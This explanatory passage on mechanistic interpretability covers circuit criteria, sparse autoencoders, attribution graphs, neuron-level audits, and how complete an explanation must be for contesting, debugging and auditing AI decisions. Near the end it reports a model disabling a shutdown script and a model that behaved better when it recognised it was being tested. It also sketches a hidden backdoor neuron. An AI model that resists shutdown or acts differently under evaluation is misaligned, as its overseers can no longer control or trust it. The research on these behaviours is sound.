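The researchers also tested the heads' roles. When they simulated a name mover attending to a name, the name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then tested what information the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. Changing the position these heads signalled had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8%. The heads therefore mainly signal where the repeated name is, rather than which name it is.

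### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues then asked whether these heads were the whole mechanism. Let F(C) be the average gap between the two names when the circuit C works normally and every other head is set to its average activation. F(M) is the average gap for the whole model M, and K is any set of heads from the circuit.

| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | They differ by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the gap |
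| Completeness | Removing any set K leaves the circuit and the model with similar gaps | The gaps differ by up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | Every head makes a difference, at least once some set K is missing | Each head accounts for at least 1% of the original gap |

Completeness matters because a model may contain two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough to perform the task. A circuit with only one copy would be perfectly faithful. But if we remove that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit stops working, while the model still performs the task using the other copy.

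The circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class at once, but badly when they removed the most damaging sets a program could find. The largest difference between the circuit and the model was 3.09, almost as large as the model's original gap of 3.56, so for some sets the circuit reflects the model's behavior very poorly. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret most of them.

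A circuit can be faithful to the full model without being complete. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers, among other components. It differed from the full model by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. But when they removed random sets of components or whole classes, the simpler circuit proved less complete than the larger one. When they used a directed search to choose what to remove, both circuits did about equally badly.

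The account also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers in their main experiments. Removing any one of these layers after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes how heads move information between words, but nobody has described the necessary work that the MLP layers do. The researchers also did not fully explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

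Even so, the account led to a successful prediction. If the model depends on detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

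### Self-repair and overlapping effects

When Wang and colleagues removed all three ordinary name movers, they expected the gap between the names to collapse, but it fell by only 5%. Eight backup heads had taken over, some of which behaved quite differently when the name movers were present. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned this backup behavior because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test the idea.

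Researchers call such compensation self-repair. It means that the effects of removing parts separately may not add up to the effect of removing them together. Kadem and Zheng point out that a common framework for judging explanations assumes that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. The amount of self-repair also varies between inputs, according to research that Hu and colleagues cite, so a fixed correction wouldn't solve the problem.

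Effects can also fail to add up in the other direction. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer, here Simba. Across three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did.

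Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. The effects were roughly additive, but a subset's effect was typically only about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Adding up separate effects would therefore overstate what the group does, whereas in GPT-2 it would understate the name movers' importance. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted strongly, so separate findings can sometimes be added with only moderate error. However, these groups were small, and Yavuz changed the neurons only at the last word of the prompt.

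Changing the answer seldom required the whole group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where a small initial margin indicated low confidence, and in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger margins after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on new data.

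### New prompts and shared parts

To combine accounts of single tasks, researchers need to know which inputs each one covers. The groups of neurons that Yavuz found also affected answers to rephrased versions of the same question, but they had much weaker effects on other two-step questions. A model may therefore use largely different neurons to answer questions of the same form about different subjects. The original account of the GPT-2 circuit was similarly limited, since it did not cover the S-inhibition heads' attention to the second "Mary" in the sentences that repeated both names.

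The same part can also have different roles in different tasks. Researchers first identified induction heads as a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. After the model sees "A B" and then another "A", these heads help it predict "B". In the name task, their output instead helps to signal the position of the repeated name. An account of GPT-2 that gave each head a single label would get one of these tasks wrong. Anyone combining the two accounts would also have to test the shared heads on prompts that involve both tasks, which neither account covers.

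Algorithms may be more stable than the components that carry them out. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components changed.

### Several accounts of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests could narrow the possible accounts of one task down to only one. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for a program to list every possible circuit and run each one on its own.

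They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543. They also took two algorithms for exclusive-or and searched for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to assign their steps to neurons.

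In a wider set of experiments with several logic gates, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of accounts, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

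These totals somewhat overstate the problem. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and a circuit only had to reproduce the right answers, which is the weakest of Wang and colleagues' criteria. But the 159 assignments passed a test based on intervention and include two different algorithms, so passing that test doesn't show that an account is the only correct one.

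### Mappings that make any algorithm fit

Causal abstraction has a further weakness if researchers can choose any rule for translating activations into the algorithm's variables. In the exclusive-or example, each variable corresponded to one neuron. Real networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers use a mapping that first transforms all of a layer's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

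- the possible inputs could be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart;
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly speaking, a layer's activations then identify the input. A complicated enough mapping can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and set activations that produce the required output. The match therefore comes from the mapping's computation and depends little on the network's own steps.

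Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the name task that has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. When they used a flexible mapping, language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly on test sentences, even though these models could not do the task. By the usual standard, researchers would have concluded that these untrained networks were carrying out the algorithm.

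The complexity of the mapping was still informative. As one model trained, simpler mappings became sufficient, and linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once training was complete. We would expect this if the model gradually learned to represent the order of the names in an accessible way.

### Restricting the mappings or accepting several accounts

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, as most researchers already do. Sutter and colleagues accept that their result does not apply to linear mappings, but object that the restriction rests on an assumption about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that violate this assumption. It also reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a variable of this kind non-linearly. The restriction therefore seems reasonable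 for language models, as long as researchers state it and remember that a failed match may be due to the mapping.

Another option is to treat the mapping as part of the explanation and count its length. Under the description-length rule of Gauderis and colleagues, an account that put all the calculation into the mapping would be very long and would rank below a simpler one. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one account even in their small networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

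Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several accounts. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics can describe the same motion and make identical predictions, and an engineer may only need an account that predicts a network's behaviour and helps to control it. McCracken and colleagues' proposal fits this view, because Clock and Pizza could each correctly describe different networks in detail while a more abstract description covers both. But two accounts at the same level can't both be right if they predict different results for the same intervention. Networks B and C, for example, have identical outputs until someone deletes the neuron they share.

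To narrow the choice, researchers can therefore demand more of each account. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring it to cover all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out, much as Wang and colleagues' completeness test does. Many of the 85 exclusive-or circuits would probably fail such a test, because each would have to explain why the network still works when other parts take over. However, testing every subset of a circuit's parts can require a very large number of experiments. Yavuz could try every subset of 12 neurons, but the 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit have about 67 million subsets, and the random ones that Wang and colleagues tried did not reveal the large failures that their directed search found.

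## How much of a large language model has been accounted for?

The GPT-2 circuit for choosing names has 26 attention heads and covers one kind of sentence. Researchers can't account for a whole language model by explaining one task after another, because nobody has a list of everything a model does. They also look for parts they can describe once and reuse to explain any task. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but for years most researchers considered them impossible to interpret.

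### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Another neuron, in an image classifier, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

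Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that this is only one possible explanation.

Suppose a network has to represent three concepts with only two units, whose activations can be positive or negative. It can represent concept A by the activations (1, 0), B by (−0.5, 0.87) and C by (−0.5, −0.87). A later ReLU neuron detects a concept by using that concept's activations as its weights, with no bias.

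| Concepts present | Activations | A detected | B detected | C detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

This works perfectly when only one concept is present. When two are present, the later neurons detect each at half strength, so superposition is useful mainly for concepts that seldom occur together. The first unit changes its activation for all three concepts, so it would look polysemantic, although each pattern stands for only one concept.

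### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right explanation, researchers should look for patterns instead of single neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which Kamath and colleagues used to explain attention scores, find such patterns automatically. As *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the method, researchers record a model's activations on a large amount of text, train the autoencoder on them, and then interpret the features it has learned. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

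f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a list f of feature strengths. This list is usually much longer than x. The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild x from the list. Each column of W₂ is one feature's pattern, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b and c to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

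The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two.

An autoencoder with three features could find A, B and C in the two-unit network, but its reconstruction would still be imperfect. If A is present at full strength and the autoencoder assigns it a strength of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder assigns A a strength of 0.9 and leaves a tenth of the activation unexplained, even though it has the right feature. In real models, the error also includes anything the features don't represent.

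*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. Some had the effects their labels suggested. For example, when the researchers activated a feature for Arabic script, the model wrote Arabic. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

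The features an autoencoder finds depend on how many the researchers allow. *Towards Monosemanticity* varied the number from 512 to over 131,000 and found that features split as it grew. For example, one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three more specific ones. A larger autoencoder can reduce its loss by splitting features this way, whether or not the model treats the three kinds of base64 text differently. If the three kinds produce slightly different activations, a single feature can reproduce only what they share. Three features can reproduce each kind more exactly, and because only one of them needs to be active at a time, the sparsity penalty doesn't increase.

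A general feature can also miss cases that have specific features of their own. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how a general feature for American cities can cover every city except New York and Los Angeles, because those two have their own features. They also looked for a feature that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku output "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with that word, and no feature was active for all twelve.

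A feature that looks meaningful may not reflect anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show it responding to photographs of people. Researchers therefore need interventions like the one with Arabic script as well as convincing labels.

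### Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but not how the network gets from one feature to the next. Ameisen and colleagues address this with a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce what the MLP layers do. Its features at layer l read the residual stream x there and contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

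a(l) = JumpReLU(W(l) × x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ D(k, l) × a(k)

The sum runs over all layers k up to l. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. ŷ(l) is the attempted copy of the MLP's output at layer l. Training minimises the error plus a sparsity penalty, as with a sparse autoencoder.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers. The largest one built for an 18-layer language model had ten million features, with about 88 active at each token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's for 50% of test prompts. The researchers chose prompts that the original answered correctly but without great confidence, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text. Even so, small errors in each layer often add up to a different answer.

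To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make two changes. They add the transcoder's errors back in as "error nodes", and they freeze the attention weights at the values the original model computed for that prompt. The result gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes supply whatever was missing. The attribution graph shows how strongly each active feature affected later features and the output. With attention frozen, the effect of feature s on feature t is simply

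effect = strength of s × weight from s to t

and the effects on t add up to its total input.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains two main kinds of path. One kind handles the last digits, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes sums ending in 5. The other kind works with the approximate sizes of the numbers and promotes sums near 92, and together the two kinds produce 95.

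The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of selected features in the original model. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had kept the approximate size of the sum but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the answer was 91. The two kinds of path seem largely separate, as the graph suggests, but the graph doesn't predict the model's exact answer when one of them is disrupted.

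Addition is also an unusually easy case, because researchers can test a feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several features when relying only on examples of text. For instance, they had thought the "6 plus 9" feature represented any sum ending in 5. Nobody can test a feature for a vaguer concept, such as a harmful request, on every relevant input.

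The graphs don't show why the model attended where it did. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph shows only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the match with "Aunt" that Kamath and colleagues later traced. Error nodes can leave even more unexplained. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

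The transcoder may also take different steps from the original model. For an analogy about capitals, the graph from a simpler transcoder with separate features for each layer contained a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model has such a chain, the graph leaves it out. In general, interventions in the replacement and original models had similar effects one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the effects diverged considerably over further layers.

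*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the explanations are partial, because a full graph can have millions of connections. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes a graph about ten times smaller but reduces the share of behaviour it explains by 20%.

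Other researchers have since extended the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring how language models work inside, hosts replications by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Its catalogue now includes circuit tracing with interpretable attention, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, and natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences.

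### Models trained with few connections

Another way to avoid a tangled network is to train one that has few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They then used a program to search for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks when everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

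One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
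4. It copies the second neuron's signal, which makes the model produce the matching mark.

A more complicated circuit decides whether to close one list or two. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. This is a stronger test than the 16-fold reduction because the researchers used the mechanism to predict a failure they had not yet seen. Dense models of similar ability also failed on these lists.

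*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that in transformers where most weights are zero, researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in dense models.

However, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. An explanation of a specially trained model also isn't a post-hoc explanation of the dense models people use. To connect the two, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar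 experiment with colons had a weaker effect. These results show that some concepts carry over between the models, but they don't yet show that the dense model uses the same circuits.

### The return to neurons

Meanwhile, other researchers began to doubt that dense models were so tangled. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations and then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output. Earlier comparisons between neurons and autoencoder features had used the numbers in this output, each of which mixes the activations of all the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the activations themselves in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

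They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They scored each neuron's contribution to that choice, kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their average activations. The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller than those from the mixtures. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing those 200 almost eliminated it. The circuits were as small as those made of autoencoder features and had no error nodes.

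Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, found that transcoder features were clearly easier to interpret than neurons, even after they removed weak activations. Both results can be right, because a small set of neurons can control a behaviour even if each is hard to describe. Ameisen and colleagues also used varied text, which covers much more than the choice between "have" and "has".

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons are easy to describe as well. Cammarata was the first author of the curve-detector study and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. His working hypothesis is that what looks like a set of unrelated concepts is usually one concept that has grown offshoots during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".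 Someone who saw only that the neuron detected "iy" and "do it yourself" would think it was polysemantic.

His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When he gave the network modern architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller ones should have packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, with one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This counts against superposition as the reason for the original network's hard-to-interpret layers, but it doesn't show that the same is true of language models, which have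 far more to represent.

For those, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that his figure depends on how many weak activations he includes and what he counts as one job. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of one job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several tests in current use, such as whether a unit has a short description or a single causal role, and notes that the same unit can pass one and fail another.

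His colleagues provide more systematic tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This means the model's prediction for any one token depends mostly on a small minority of these neurons. The rest aren't useless, because different neurons are strongly active for different tokens.

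The researchers next traced what activated each neuron in different texts and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model used the descriptions in three tests:

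- It could tell passages that activated a neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy.
- It could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.
- It could predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers silenced the neuron and put these predictions in its place, they undid 73% of the damage that they could have restored.

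The first test is fairly easy, since a vague description such as "places in the American West" would also distinguish most passages about Colorado from random text. The third is much harder to pass with a vague description, because the predicted values have to work inside the model. But the 73% is a share of the damage that the best possible prediction could undo, not of all the damage. If silencing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible prediction could undo 8 of them, the descriptions would undo about 5.8.

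Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes research by people outside the company more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the findings.

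In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output, not only what activates them. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

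One neuron in a Llama model is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that the model usually stores a fact across many neurons, but these neurons generally represent related concepts, so the fact is still readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

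### Criticisms of the neuron results

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects to how Tigges and colleagues counted. The model also has a shared expert that is active for every token, and they left its neurons untouched. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or 7.8%, but counting the shared expert raises the share to about 18%. If the researchers had ranked all these neurons together, they would have needed 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. That is still a small minority, so this objection weakens the headline figure more than the conclusion.

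The same critics measured 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though these make up a smaller share of the total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The rising number makes a complete account harder, because explaining a single token means considering the neurons that matter, however small their share.

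testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would hold for unusual inputs such as gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Those are the inputs for which people most need an explanation, and the attribution graph for the scrambled malware request shows how badly a method can do on them.

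*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) also offers contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It finds that combinations of neurons called principal components are both easier to understand and more faithful to the network's function than single neurons. This is compatible with Cammarata's claim about modern architectures, since he also found the older InceptionV1 messy. But it means researchers should test whether a network's neurons are readable before relying on them.

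### From parts to organisation

Even if every neuron had an accurate description, we would still need to know how the neurons work together. Suppose a mechanism has ten steps and a researcher describes each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole description is right only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. With 50 steps, it is right about 8% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, and if they cluster in the same difficult cases, the whole description will be right more often. But a researcher can also describe every step correctly and still be wrong about how the steps connect.

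Attribution graphs provide a rough measurement of this effect. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a completeness score, the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. Their replacement score is stricter: it is the share of influence on the output that they can follow all the way back to the prompt without reaching an error node. These are the scores for one example prompt, with the average number of steps from prompt to output for another:

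| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The two transcoders explain nearly the same share of each step, but the one with longer paths explains much less of the whole. Raising the share per step to the power of the path length gives similar figures for the whole, since 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is 0.60 and 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is 0.40. The match may be partly luck, because the steps come from a different prompt.

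The 73% in the Goodfire study is for single neurons, with the rest of the model working normally, so it can't show how well the descriptions would work together. A much harder test would replace all the important neurons at once with values predicted from their descriptions. The replacement model that matched the original for 50% of prompts comes closest to such a test, but it used the transcoder's exact calculations rather than descriptions of them.

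Connections are also harder to interpret than parts. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs. The weights between transcoder features don't depend on the prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues tried to infer general rules from them. They found many large weights between features that are never active together, so those connections never affect the model. Most connections made sense when they considered only features active in addition problems, but they found the connections in the model as a whole difficult to understand.

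By late 2026, then, researchers can describe many of the parts of some large language models, but they have worked out how the parts are organised only for particular prompts and simple tasks:

| Method | Model | What it accounts for | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | One-layer transformer, Claude 3 Sonnet | Recurring patterns in activations | Reconstruction errors, and how the model computes and uses the patterns |
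| Attribution graphs | 18-layer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Main steps for single prompts, with satisfying insight for about a quarter | Why heads attend where they do, error nodes, and rules that hold across prompts |
| Weight-sparse training | Small models of Python code | Circuits for a few simple tasks, down to single weights | Complex tasks, and most of what dense models do |
| Neuron circuits (Arora and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | About 200 neurons that control verb agreement | Most other tasks, and the role of attention |
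| Neuron audit (Cammarata) | Qwen3-32B | One main job for an estimated 90% of neuron poles | An agreed definition of one job, and how the neurons work together |
| Neuron descriptions (Tigges and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | When single neurons are strongly active, and 73% of the restorable damage from silencing one | Weak activations, unusual inputs, and whether the descriptions work together |
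| Neuron outputs (Shone and Dunlap) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Which concept a neuron adds, with two unrelated ones at once in about 1% of cases or fewer | How the contributions of many neurons combine |

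## How complete must an account be for the uses people have for it?

Nobody has a complete mechanistic account of a large language model, but most people who want an explanation need much less. How complete an explanation they need depends on how they plan to use it.

### Contesting a decision

Suppose the bank recorded the refused loan applicant's debt as 28, but she owes 22. With the correct figure, her score would be 4 instead of −2, and the bank would lend to her. To win her case, she needs to know which data the bank used, what values it recorded, and that correcting her debt would change the result. An explanation that gives her these three facts is complete for her purpose, even if it doesn't mention either of the network's neurons.

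Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act similarly gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that score credit. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it probably matters most when an official makes the decision with a system's help.

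Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations would satisfy Article 86, because they reveal so little about the rest of a model. They cite research showing that a dishonest provider can manipulate explanation methods, and that a developer can build a model whose explanations always look harmless. The applicant therefore needs a way to check the bank's explanation, such as having the bank rerun her application with the corrected debt. If she suspects that the bank treats all newcomers unfairly, she needs a functional account that covers other applicants too.

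Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it automatically, and override or stop it. A loan officer, for example, would need to know which kinds of applicants the system is unreliable for. This calls for a rough functional account that states which cases it covers. Neither article requires a mechanistic account.

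The Act scheduled both articles to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Whether a bank already has to comply with Article 14 depends on whether lawmakers approved a delay.

### Debugging

A developer fixing a fault needs to find a change that removes it. A partial account is usually enough, because the developer can test the repair.

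In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a case where they didn't have to look inside the model. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even after a request to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation, but the model's chain of thought suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

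Partial explanations can also help improve a network's design. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that was the best of its time.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Prediction requires a functional account whose range includes the new inputs. If the new inputs resemble the old ones, testing alone may be enough. If a model makes no errors on 3,000 inputs drawn at random from those it will meet in use, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000.

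The calculation doesn't apply if the inputs in use differ from the test inputs. Knowledge of the mechanism can then help, as it did when Gao and colleagues used it to predict that their sparse model would fail on long nested lists. But readable parts don't guarantee better predictions. Nanda and colleagues expected classifiers built from a few sparse-autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary classifiers, and they mostly didn't.

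### Ruling out hidden behaviour

Suppose a dishonest programmer adds a third neuron to the loan network, which raises the score by

100 × max(0, years at address − 90)

Nobody in the bank's records has lived at one address for that long, so the neuron is at zero for every real applicant. The old two-neuron description still predicts every decision on record. But anyone who claims to have lived at an address for 95 years gets 500 extra points and can borrow even if they already owe half a million euros.

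One such applicant is enough to prove that the hidden behaviour exists. To prove that no such behaviour exists, an examiner needs either a functional account that holds for every possible input or a mechanistic account that includes everything that could produce it. Explaining a high percentage of behaviour does not prove this, since the old description explains 100% of the recorded decisions. A good explanation can leave out irrelevant detail, as Kästner and Crook argue, but here the examiner must first show that the detail is irrelevant. Such a proof is a long way off for large language models, since attribution graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts.

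Language models add a further difficulty, because they may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Nanda and colleagues report that in Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at noticing that it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt about being tested and a prompt about real use. When they subtracted this difference during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

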